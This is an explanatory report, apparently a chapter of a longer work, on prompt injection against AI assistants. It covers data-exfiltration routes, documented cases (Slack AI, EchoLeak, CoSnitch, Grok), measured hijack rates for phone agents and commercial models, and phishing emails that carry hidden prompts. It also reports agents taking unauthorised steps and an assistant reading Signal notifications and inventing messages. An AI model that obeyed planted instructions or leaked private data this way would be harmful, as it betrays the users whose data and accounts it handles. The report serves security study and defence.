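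Google now describes its work on injection as continuous, and Gavish writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google's staff and automated systems look for new attacks, and the company pays outside researchers who report them. Google then generates variants of each attack to test and retrain its defences. Gavish says that training Gemini to ignore malicious instructions has made attacks less successful, but gives no figures.

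SafeBreach argues that such fixes do not go deep enough. As long as one model receives both the system's instructions and text from outside, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre describes the same weakness. The classifier that Google improved in November 2025 is a probabilistic control, so it can stop known attacks without removing that weakness.

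## How does private data leave through a hijacked assistant?

To steal data through an assistant, an attacker must get the assistant to read private data and pass it on. This requires all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate outward.

A hijacked assistant can leak private data only if it can access that data, reads untrusted text containing an attacker's instructions, and can send data out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the leak. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 cases in which researchers had found all three in real products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023.

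### Why input-layer assistants meet all three conditions

Each condition is needed for something people want an assistant to do. Finding a detail in old messages requires access to private data. Summarising new messages means reading what strangers wrote, and answering them means sending something out.

Apple designed Siri AI with this problem in mind, as one of its engineers explained in *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a question session at the company's June developer conference. The design combines deterministic controls, such as confirmation prompts, with probabilistic ones, such as marking text as untrusted so that the model is less likely to obey it.

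Users can also bring the three conditions together themselves. Someone might connect a mailbox to an assistant one month, let it read notifications the next and later let it send replies, and each step might seem harmless. Willison warns that vendors cannot protect people who mix tools this way.

Developers could remove any of the three conditions from a phone assistant, but some removals would make it less useful than others. Without private data, the assistant could not answer most personal questions. Developers can still remove particular secrets, and Apple advises them to redact sensitive details before the text reaches the model, because the model cannot leak what it never received. An assistant that ignored untrusted text could still polish its owner's sentences, but it could not summarise a chat.

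Blocking the routes by which data can leave is usually the defence that least reduces an assistant's usefulness. For example, a summariser can still be useful if it shows only plain text on the screen. However, finding every route is difficult, and Willison considers the possibilities "almost limitless". Blocking them also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, since a hijacked assistant that cannot send anything might still delete photos or spend money.

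### Four types of outward route

In published cases, private data has left through links and images, messages the assistant sends, web requests its tools make, and records other people can read.

**Links and images.** A web address can contain data, and whoever runs the server sees the whole address that a device requests. If an assistant writes private data into an address, the data leaves as soon as something requests that address.

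Some leaks require the victim to click a link. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could extract data from private channels in Slack, a workplace chat service, through its AI search feature. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, the attacker only had to post in a public channel, which the victim did not need to have joined. When the victim later asked Slack AI about something private, such as a secret key kept in a private channel, the answer could contain a link with the key in its address. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker (Willison, 2024, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*).

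Other addresses load without a click. Many apps fetch images as soon as they display a message, and chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch a linked page to show a preview with its title and a picture. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes Johann Rehberger's finding that a hijacked chatbot could leak data through these previews.

An app can close this route by loading images only from a fixed list of servers and removing links to other sites. Users then can't see images from other servers or click through to many of the sources behind an answer. Turning off link previews is a smaller loss. An app that posts in Slack can do this for its own messages, and readers lose only the title and picture.

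**Messages and emails.** An assistant that can write to people can send them private data. The usual safeguard is to show the user the recipient and the text and wait for approval, which makes delegating the task less convenient. Approval also works badly for someone who is driving and cannot look at the screen.

Limiting the assistant to safe recipients is less disruptive, but data can still leak. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that could email its own user without approval. The user could already access the data, but the inbox loaded images in these emails from outside servers, so opening an email could send data to an attacker. That data could include download links that opened the user's files without a further login.

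**Web requests.** An assistant that summarises web pages has to request them, and a hijacked one can put private data in the request. The user may see nothing unusual, because the assistant normally fetches pages. Yair's notification attack on Gemini also opened web addresses, which could reveal the user's approximate location.

A developer could let the tool fetch only approved sites or addresses the user has supplied, or make it ask before contacting a new one. Under the strictest limit, an assistant could still summarise a page the user chose but could not follow its links or research a subject across the open web. Asking each time preserves those functions but interrupts the user often.

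**Records that others can read.** A hijacked assistant can leak data without contacting the attacker by writing it somewhere the attacker can look. The example in Apple's talk is a tool that posts messages to a public feed. Willison describes a real case in which a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, met all three conditions by itself. It let an assistant read public reports that anyone could file, open the user's private projects and publish proposed changes.

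Requiring approval before the assistant publishes anything would close this route, as would preventing any single task from both reading private material and writing to a public place. With either restriction, the assistant could no longer keep a shared document or project up to date unattended.

Closing the route during one task may not be enough, because an assistant can meet the three conditions at different times. Apple's engineers give the example of a kitchen timer with a text label. Setting a timer discloses nothing, but an injected instruction could make the assistant write more instructions into the label. When the user later asks which timers are running, that text enters a new conversation, which may have access to different data and tools. Apple's system therefore uses the current situation to decide whether to ask for confirmation, even for an action as minor as setting a timer.

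### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a company's emails and documents to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot could draw on an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, so any of these might be in its context during an attack.

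An attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the instructions, Copilot put private details into the address of an image in its answer. When the employee's app tried to load the image, it sent the details out.

Researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click flaw because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything in Copilot's answer. The employee did have to use Copilot, but someone who has it at work will do that sooner or later. The Gemini calendar attack needed slightly more from the user, usually another reply after Gemini had read the malicious text.

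*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, describes three Microsoft controls that failed to stop this attack. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions did not recognise the email as malicious. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed some forms of link. The app also restricted which servers could supply images, but one of the permitted Microsoft services would fetch content from other servers on request. Any assistant that relies on a list of approved sites could fail in the same way if a genuine service on the list is unsafe.

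Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished in May 2025. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June, the day Aim Labs disclosed its research, and said there was no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known instance of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system. Slack AI and most of the products on Willison's list were also in public use, and none of these cases, including EchoLeak, has a known victim. Aim Labs makes the narrower and more plausible claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability anyone had found.

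Reddy and Gujral also consider what would have stopped the attack. One option is for Copilot to leave out email from outside the company when it answers questions about internal projects, unless the user asks for it. EchoLeak would then have failed at the start, but Copilot would also have ignored a client's email about the project, which the employee might have needed. They also suggest stricter limits on where images can be loaded from, and human approval when outside content is involved.

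Reddy and Gujral rate eight such safeguards in a grid, which is better read as their reasoning about the attack than as a measurement. They describe the results as coming from tests, but say elsewhere that they ran no experiments. They also mark the restriction on outside email as failing to prevent the final leak, although they write that it would defeat EchoLeak by design.

### The Copilot and Grok cases of August 2026

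The security company Varonis found a different flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, and called it CoSnitch. According to *CoSnitch* (2026), the attack started with a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site. Clicking it opened Copilot in the victim's signed-in session and immediately ran the attacker's instructions as if the victim had typed them.

Copilot could then search its own chat history and any services the victim had connected to it, such as Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar and OneDrive. In one test it found an email containing a password in plain text, and it sent the result to the researchers' server by requesting a web page. Because Copilot routinely requested web pages when summarising sites, the victim would have had little reason to notice.

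Unlike a typical indirect injection, the link delivered the attacker's text as the user's own request. An assistant has to trust its user, so a model trained to distrust emails and web pages might still have trusted this text. Varonis also found a conventional injection, in which a web page could plant false instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when Copilot summarised it. Changing the account password did not remove them.

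Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10 and recorded no exploitation. It credited three finders, including a Microsoft employee, so Varonis may not have been the only one to notice the problem.

Reports of the case differ on when Microsoft was told and which product was affected. Varonis says it told Microsoft in December 2025, but Techzine's *Copilot reveals how it got hacked* gives November. Techzine also names the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business assistant involved in EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisory lists "Copilot Web" and Varonis names Copilot Personal. Both are more reliable than Techzine on which product was affected.

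According to Techzine, Microsoft stopped links from placing text directly in Copilot's input box in February 2026. It released the full fix on 18 August. Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, recommends that users disconnect any service they are not actively using. This limits what any future flaw could expose.

The other August case concerned Grok, xAI's assistant. Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa AI showed that a malicious web page could make Grok disclose the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and conversation history. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. Grok's safety checks did not recognise the page's instructions, because they became readable only while Grok was processing the page. A filter that checks text only when it arrives can miss instructions that become readable later.

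Some of this data may have been in the conversation before Grok took any action. Willison reports in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that in 2024 Grok's standing instructions began with the user's name, account handle and location. If xAI had kept that design, every conversation contained private data even when the user had connected no other service.

Adversa reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026. *Zero-Click Grok Chat History Theft* (Paganini, 2026) reports that xAI acknowledged the report but then stopped replying. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) reports that xAI had still taken no action by 25 August. Adversa withheld some details because the flaw was unfixed, so outsiders know less about it than about the Microsoft cases. Adversa also tested the method on Gemini, where the reported effect was content that Gemini would normally refuse to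 produce, rather than stolen data.

These cases are closely relevant to assistants built into phone keyboards and operating systems, although none of them involved one. Phone assistants also read mail, chats and web pages, and several can send messages or open web addresses.

### How vendors responded

The table lists the four main cases in order of disclosure.

| Case | Entry point | Data exposed | Way out | Fix |
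|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Post in a public channel | Content of private channels | Link the victim clicks | Slack announced a patch on 21 August 2024, a day after publication |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Email | Mail, files and chats that Copilot could reach | Image that loads automatically | Reported January 2025, fixed May 2025 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal, 2026 | Link the victim clicks | Connected mail (including a password), files, calendar; chat history | Web request | Reported December 2025, partly fixed February 2026, fully fixed 18 August 2026 |
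| Grok, 2026 | Web page the user asks Grok to summarise | Name, approximate location, subscription level, conversation history | Web request | Reported 3 June 2026, no fix by 25 August 2026 |

Slack's patch time of one day is counted from when the flaw became public, so Slack may not have been the fastest. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* describes the patch as a response to phishing by people inside the same workspace. That is a narrower problem than the data theft PromptArmor had demonstrated, so it is unclear how much of the problem Slack fixed.

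The other times are counted from the private report. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and about eight to fix CoSnitch, although its February measure may have blocked part of the CoSnitch attack much earlier. Google took 89 days to confirm a fix for the Gemini notification attack. By late August, Grok had gone nearly twelve weeks without a fix. That is not long by comparison, but Microsoft and Google were working on repairs during their delays, while xAI had stopped answering. In 2024, xAI had also closed several reports of similar flaws in Grok as "Informational", meaning it did not treat them as vulnerabilities to fix.

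All the companies can change their assistants on their own servers, so a repair reaches every user at once, but outsiders cannot inspect it. In its CoSnitch advisory, Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the flaw but doesn't explain how.

Willison finds that vendors usually respond by blocking the route the stolen data took, while the assistant remains open to injected instructions. Microsoft partly fits this pattern. After EchoLeak, it reportedly removed certain links and images from incoming outside content, which addressed the method EchoLeak used. It also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts, which comes closer to addressing the cause. Even so, a year later, in June 2026, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, three linked bugs in Microsoft 365 Copilot's business search that could expose emails, calendar entries and files after one click on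 a link to a genuine Microsoft address, The Next Web reported.

In 2026 Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, CoSnitch and a third Copilot flaw, Reprompt, which also began with a click on a link. Kantra attributes all three to Copilot treating an attacker's instructions as the user's. Microsoft's February measure addressed this cause more directly than a block on outgoing data would have, because it limited how a link could supply a request. But it did nothing about instructions in web pages, and Microsoft has not said whether the August fix goes further.

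Vendors have good reason to block the routes through which data leaves. Nobody can fully fix the underlying cause as long as models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and a deterministic block on a route works however an attacker words the message. But vendors mostly block routes one at a time, after a researcher has found each one. A stronger fix would close every outward route whenever private data and untrusted text are in the context together. Some experimental systems attempt this by tracking where each piece of data may flow.

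## How often do these attacks succeed, and are criminals using them?

In Android phone tests published in 2026, planted instructions took control of AI agents in 7% to 86% of cases. The rate depended on the agent, the model and how hard the attacker tried. Anthropic and OpenAI report rates below 4% for several models they released in 2026, though some of their other results are much higher. None of these figures covers the assistants that Apple and Google build into phones. Criminals have begun to hide instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails, but the reports do not say whether any succeeded.

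### 420 trials with planted text

*Not an A11y*, published in August 2026, tested MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two open-source frameworks that let a language model operate a phone. Both read the screen mainly through Android's accessibility interface, which can include text the phone's owner cannot see. The researchers ran each framework on physical phones with two models that anyone can download, Gemma4:31B and Qwen3.6:35B.

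They planted instructions in nine places: a notification, two kinds of window drawn over an app, hidden text in an app, a web page, a calendar event, a note, a contact record and a guide that MobileRun uses to operate particular apps. In the first eight cases, the user asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's events. The planted text was meant to make the agent look up the build number in the phone's settings, which identifies the installed software, and include it in the answer.

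The researchers read the full log of each trial and recorded three levels of failure:

- **Context drift:** the agent took the planted instruction into its reasoning, memory or plan. Merely quoting the text did not count.
- **Unauthorised action:** the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal, such as opening the settings.
- **Attack success:** the agent finished the task and revealed the build number in its answer or logs.

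| Framework and model | Drift | Unauthorised action | Success | Success through a notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 92.2% | 88.9% | 82.2% | 16 of 20 trials |
| MobileRun, Qwen | 57.8% | 56.1% | 54.4% | 5 of 20 trials |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 4 of 5 trials |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 32.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 5 trials |

The three levels matter most for Mobile-Use with Qwen, the combination that looked safest. When the instruction was in a calendar event, no attack succeeded in five trials, but the agent adopted the instruction in three of them and began to act on it in two. The success rate alone would have made the agent look fully resistant. An agent that opens the wrong app and then gives up has still done something its user did not ask for, and if the attacker had a different goal, that first step might have been harmful.

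The percentages in the table are averages that give each entry point equal weight. This makes Mobile-Use look slightly safer compared with MobileRun, because only MobileRun has the ninth entry point, the operating guide, and attacks through it succeeded in all 20 trials. A stranger could not normally alter that guide by sending a message. Excluding the guide, MobileRun's success rate falls to 80% with Gemma and 49% with Qwen, still well above Mobile-Use's 15% with Qwen.

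The notification trials most resemble the stranger's message on the example phone, because the user had asked the agent to review recent notifications. The model made more difference than the framework. All five successful attacks on Qwen in MobileRun happened when the agent had only the text from the accessibility interface. When it also received screenshots, none succeeded in ten trials. But screenshots were not a dependable defence, since they raised the average attack success rate across all entry points from 85% to 90% for Gemma in MobileRun's simpler mode.

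Planted instructions tended to work better inside something the user had asked about than in a window from an unrelated app. With Qwen on MobileRun, instructions planted in a note succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 5% for those in a window that Chrome drew over another app. A stranger's message belongs to the first group when the user asks the assistant what the message says.

### Realistic harms and attackers that adapt

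*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more harmful goals, such as sending an email to an attacker's address or spreading a malicious link. Its 142 tasks covered 13 real Android apps running in emulators (software copies of a phone). The researchers planted instructions in emails, text messages, web pages, social media posts, stored files and the responses of outside tools.

Attack success rates for the six agents ranged from 40.4% to 66.9%:

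| Agent | Attack success rate | Tasks in which the agent never reached the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9% | 12 of 142 |
| Qwen3.5 | 51.6% | 18 of 142 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2% | 24 of 142 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 22 of 142 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 44.3% | 36 of 142 |
| MAI-UI | 40.4% | 53 of 142 |

These rates include attacks that the agent only partly carried out. The range for completed attacks alone is 33% to 58%. Chen and colleagues excluded tasks in which the agent got lost before reaching the planted text, since those tasks don't show whether it would have resisted the attack. The two agents with the lowest rates, GUI-Owl and MAI-UI, are specialised for operating screens, and they also got lost most often. Chen and colleagues think this may partly explain the low rates, and suggest that agents become easier to exploit as they get better at carrying out tasks.

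Instructions in emails and text messages had high success rates against all four general-purpose models, perhaps because a message addressed to someone seems to carry authority. Instructions in the responses of outside tools succeeded least often.

Chen and colleagues also tried telling the model to treat content from the phone as untrusted. This reduced the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 3 Pro. But the agents often resisted the attack without finishing the user's task. For Qwen3.5, this happened in 20 cases, up from 2. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason at length before acting raised the attack success rate from 51.2% to 57.9%.

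The planted text in these two studies did not change in response to the agent, whereas a real attacker could revise a message that failed. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that matters by running 83 test cases on three agents, two based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the third on a small model that can run on a phone. Fixed templates from earlier research succeeded in 6.8%, 8.0% and 34.5% of cases. Attacks that a program revised after seeing the agent's response succeeded in 85.1%, 86.3% and 85.1%.

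Some of those cases used fake dialog boxes, which would require the victim to have installed a tampered app. Adaptive attacks using text that an outsider could place in an email, message or post succeeded 78% to 82% of the time. Jin and colleagues also checked whether the user might notice an attack. When attacks that were not meant to disrupt the user's task succeeded against the Gemini-based agents, the agent still completed a task it could do without interference in about two-thirds of cases. The user would have received the expected result and might have had no reason to suspect an attack.

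### What the phone tests can't settle

*Not an A11y* ran each configuration only five times per entry point and reports its success rates as descriptive. Five failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, because an attack that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Traces of earlier trials, such as a settings page left open, may also have made some later attacks easier.

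The test used the build number as a harmless stand-in for private data and counted an attack as successful when the number appeared in the agent's answer or logs, even if the attacker never received it. These trials therefore show that a stranger's text can redirect an agent, but they do not measure how often data would leave the phone. Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring that, because one of their checks is whether an email went to the attacker.

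None of the agents was a finished product from Apple or Google. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out extra safety instructions in their main test, whereas Google has added a classifier and confirmation requests to Gemini. The tests also gave the agents broad control of the phone, while Gemini can control only a selection of other apps. Real products may therefore resist attacks better. The published attacks on Gemini worked on the real product, but the reports gave no success rate. RSAC Research's tests of Apple's on-device model produced a success rate but did not cover the phone's own features.

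A determined attacker could probably succeed more often than tests with fixed attacks suggest, but a stranger sending a single message may succeed less often than the adaptive tests suggest. Jin and colleagues could watch the agent perform the user's task beforehand and had up to 15 live attempts at each case. A stranger can't see the user's screen and usually doesn't know what the user will ask. Jin and colleagues also left out notifications, because they are short and soon disappear.

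### Rates published by AI companies

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results, which vary widely by setting. In the table, "safeguards" are extra protections that the company adds around the model.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
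| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra, Luna) | Indirect injection | 3.77%, 3.32%, 2.94% |

A single attack success rate per model is not enough, because the rate depends on how the model is used. According to Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in the coding test, but a persistent attacker usually succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning. An assistant that taps and types in a phone's apps is more like the graphical interface case.

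In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, professional attackers working on 129 web environments hijacked it 31% of the time before safeguards took effect, according to VentureBeat. About two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on 24 July, gave an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 scenarios, The Decoder reports.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is much stronger evidence than zero in five. But if the scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might use, and 2.3% of those were vulnerable, the test would still find none about one time in twenty. Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. The result applies to Anthropic's own browser software and may not hold for another company's phone app that uses the same model.

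*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was better at resisting attacks typed directly into a chat than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as a stranger's message would. The article cautions against reading the test rates as the probability of a breach.

These figures can't be used to rank the two companies because they come from different tests. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is the result after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, while OpenAI's 3.77% comes from its own evaluation, which used different attacks. Gray Swan, a security firm, also works with the companies whose models it tests. The paper on its large public competition in indirect injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. These ties give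 the firm access and expertise, but its tests are not the same as an independent audit.

Newer models have already replaced these. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI warns in the system card that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same caution applies to injection tests.

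Google's account of its defences gives no success rate for attacks on Gemini. Chen, Jin and their colleagues tested Google's models inside research agents, without the protections of Google's own products, so their Gemini figures don't show how often attacks on those products succeed.

Several things could explain why the phone studies found rates many times higher than the companies did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which failed in 47.5% of Chen's scorable tasks, dates from September 2025, ten months before Opus 5. The companies also train their models against known attacks and may test them with safeguards on. Definitions differ too, since Chen and colleagues counted partial compliance. Without a test of the same current model in both settings, it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to better models and how much to easier test conditions.

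### One message to a million phones

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and someone sends the message to a million phones, it would hijack 10,000 assistants. Even a low success rate could therefore be worthwhile to criminals, since sending another message costs little. But the 10,000 figure holds only if every phone has an assistant that reads the message and has a tool able to do the damage, and if nobody blocks the sender or fixes the flaw partway through.

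Few of those assumptions are likely to hold completely. Suppose one owner in ten has given an assistant access to messages from strangers, and half of those owners ask about new messages while the attacker's message is still there. The assistant would then read the text on 50,000 phones, and a 1% success rate would give 500 hijacks. If the assistant summarised messages automatically, owners would not need to ask, and the number would double to 1,000. However, a summariser with no tools could only mislead the owner.

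It also matters whether the 1% covers one attempt or many, since published rates can be either. Opus 5's 2.0% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.02, so *p* would be about 0.13%. Sending one message to each of a million assistants would then hijack about 1,300 of them, while sending 15 different messages to each would hijack 20,000.

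Real attempts are not independent, though. When Opus 4.6 was operating a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance, an attacker would have succeeded within 15 attempts about 95% of the time, and almost certainly within 200. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others.

The same unevenness could apply across phones, because millions of them may run the same model with the same settings. An average of 1% might mean that every message works on one phone in a hundred, or that one message in a hundred works on nearly every phone and the rest fail everywhere. A message sent to a million phones would hijack 10,000 on average in either case, but in the second it would usually hijack none and occasionally hijack almost all of them. An attacker who first found out which messages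 worked would do far better than the average, which is the main reason to take Jin's adaptive results seriously.

A campaign of that size would also be easy to notice, and the company could end it with a single fix on its servers. This gives less protection to someone an attacker has singled out, because a few messages may never attract attention.

### Phishing emails written for two readers

Criminals have already tried to influence AI assistants through email. In July 2025, the security company Barracuda reported that its analysts had found malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking messages (*Threat Spotlight*, 2025). *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes Barracuda's October 2026 findings on phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

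*Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes two of Barracuda's examples. One email contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient to open, the password, and hidden instructions meant to influence how an assistant summarised the email. These instructions could lead the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent, and a recipient who had ignored it might then look at it again. The other email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task to its summary, which was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who did so could send money to the attacker.

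Neither attack needs an assistant that can take actions. The assistant only has to repeat something false to a person who then acts on it. These attacks are less dramatic than opening someone's windows through Gemini, but probably more practical for criminals, because changing payment details is an old fraud and hidden text is easy to add. If the assistant ignores the text, the phishing email still has its usual chance of working, so a low success rate need not put criminals off. Apollo Raines, a software developer whom Arntz quotes, says people have learned to distrust emails but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant".

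Barracuda's findings are good evidence that criminals are trying this, but much weaker evidence that it works. Arntz gives no number of victims and notes that hidden text may never reach the model, depending on how the tool extracts and prepares the email. Barracuda sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but it is also well placed to see such messages.

There is less evidence of attacks on phones. The published cases involve email, which an operating system's assistant may well read, but none shows an attacker hijacking a phone assistant. There is no sign that anyone used the Gemini notification flaw, EchoLeak or CoSnitch in a real attack, but this conclusion depends largely on what the companies could detect in their own records. A false line in a summary might leave no obvious trace in those records, and a person who acted on it might blame an ordinary scam.

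Real injection attacks may still be as rare as Google's Andy Wen said in 2025, but Barracuda's emails show that they now happen outside researchers' demonstrations.

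## What do today's permissions let an assistant reach?

If the owner agrees, a third-party assistant can read almost every notification on an Android phone or almost every file on a Mac, and it can operate other apps on either device. Google and Apple designed most of these permissions for smartwatches, screen readers and backup software, which do roughly the same thing every time they run. An AI assistant decides what to do partly from the text it reads, and a permission that only controls which data an app can open doesn't limit how that text affects the assistant's actions.

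### Notification access

Android's notification access lets a companion app copy a phone's notifications to another device, such as a watch or a Windows PC. The phone's owner turns it on or off for each app in the settings. An assistant with this access can read new messages from any chat app that shows their text in notifications, even if the chat app encrypts its messages and does nothing to support the assistant.

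People can give an assistant access without realising how far it extends. This happened with Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026 and that passed 10 million downloads by November. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, although she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

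Meta replied that these were isolated incidents and that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026). Both accounts could be true if people accept notification access while setting up Muse without thinking of it as access to Signal. They would not have seen this access in Muse's list of connected services, because it does not require connecting Signal.

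The posts are weak evidence on their own, because Muse also made things up. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team explained internally that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it seemed to invent messages in response. Reuters therefore tested the Signal route itself, with help from Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages through its notification permission on an Android phone, but the same requests failed on an iPhone.

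Withdrawing the permission closes this route but also stops the assistant from reading new messages aloud. EFF suggests the milder step of changing what each chat app shows in its notifications. If a notification shows only that a message has arrived, the assistant can read little more than that. Android's own notification filtering hides only one-time codes, not chat messages.

### Accessibility services

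Android's accessibility services let a screen reader read the text in every app and press the buttons for a disabled user. An AI agent needs the same two abilities to operate a phone. An assistant with this permission can open a chat and scroll back through older messages, or open the banking app and read the balance, unless the app's developer has hidden that part of the screen.

The owner switches each service on or off in the accessibility settings. The setting does not record whether the owner needs the service because of a disability or just finds it convenient, so Google has to rely on what developers declare.

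Signal now tries by default to stop assistants from reading its screen. On 20 November 2026 it announced that it was blocking the screenshots that Siri AI and Gemini use (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*). On Android, the block turns on when Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents*). Users can turn the block off after a warning that doing so may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own.

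Whittaker calls the block "incomplete" because an agent may still reach Signal content through the device's files. The block has also not been confirmed to prevent access through notifications, which is how Muse read Signal on Android.

### Control of a Mac

On a Mac, two permissions give apps similar access. Screen Recording lets an app capture the display, which people need to share their screen on a video call. Accessibility was meant for assistive technology, but window managers and automation tools use it too. In the Reuters tests, Muse read Signal on a Mac through Apple's accessibility and screenshot tools.

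During testing of macOS 27, Apple renamed the Accessibility permission "Device Control and Data Access", which describes it better. An app with this permission can read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to Hackett's *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (2026).

macOS 27 also gave employees more say over work computers. Companies could previously grant Accessibility to their security software without asking the person using the Mac. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a developer reported that users could now turn the permission off. An Apple engineer confirmed that this was intended: "We really want the user to be in control here." Makers of security software disliked the change because employees could disable protection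 their company required. For someone whose employer installs an AI assistant, it is a useful safeguard.

macOS 27.3 splits the permission in two. Assistive technology keeps the name Accessibility, and its developers can apply to Apple for an entitlement, a right that Apple attaches to a particular app. Other software has to use a new permission called System & App Protection Override. With that, the owner can choose which apps an assistant may control, allowing Mail but not Messages, for example.

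The owner can also make an app ask for permission each time, and a menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that some testers have complained that they cannot dismiss the indicator.

An owner can still give an app full control by letting it bypass the protections. The app can then see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke, as Apple warns on a support page quoted in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026).

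### Full Disk Access

Since macOS 10.15, an app has needed the user's consent to read files in places such as Documents, Downloads and iCloud Drive, according to Apple's platform security guide. Full Disk Access largely removes these restrictions so that backup software can copy everything. It also lets an app read the user's mail, messages, browsing history and backups.

In practice, people have granted Full Disk Access much more widely. Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, has given it to disk utilities, a design program and Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, to avoid repeated permission prompts while he works. A request for Full Disk Access from an AI assistant may therefore seem routine.

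macOS 27 made the permission somewhat less powerful. Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes a researcher who noticed two changes. Apple moved the database that records the user's privacy choices, so software with Full Disk Access can no longer alter them. It also began shielding the stored data of some apps. Terminal could not open the Firefox browser's profile folder, but the folder of a password manager called MacPass was still open. The researcher traced this to a list of selected apps built into the system, which Apple can apparently update remotely.

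### The dispute over Messages

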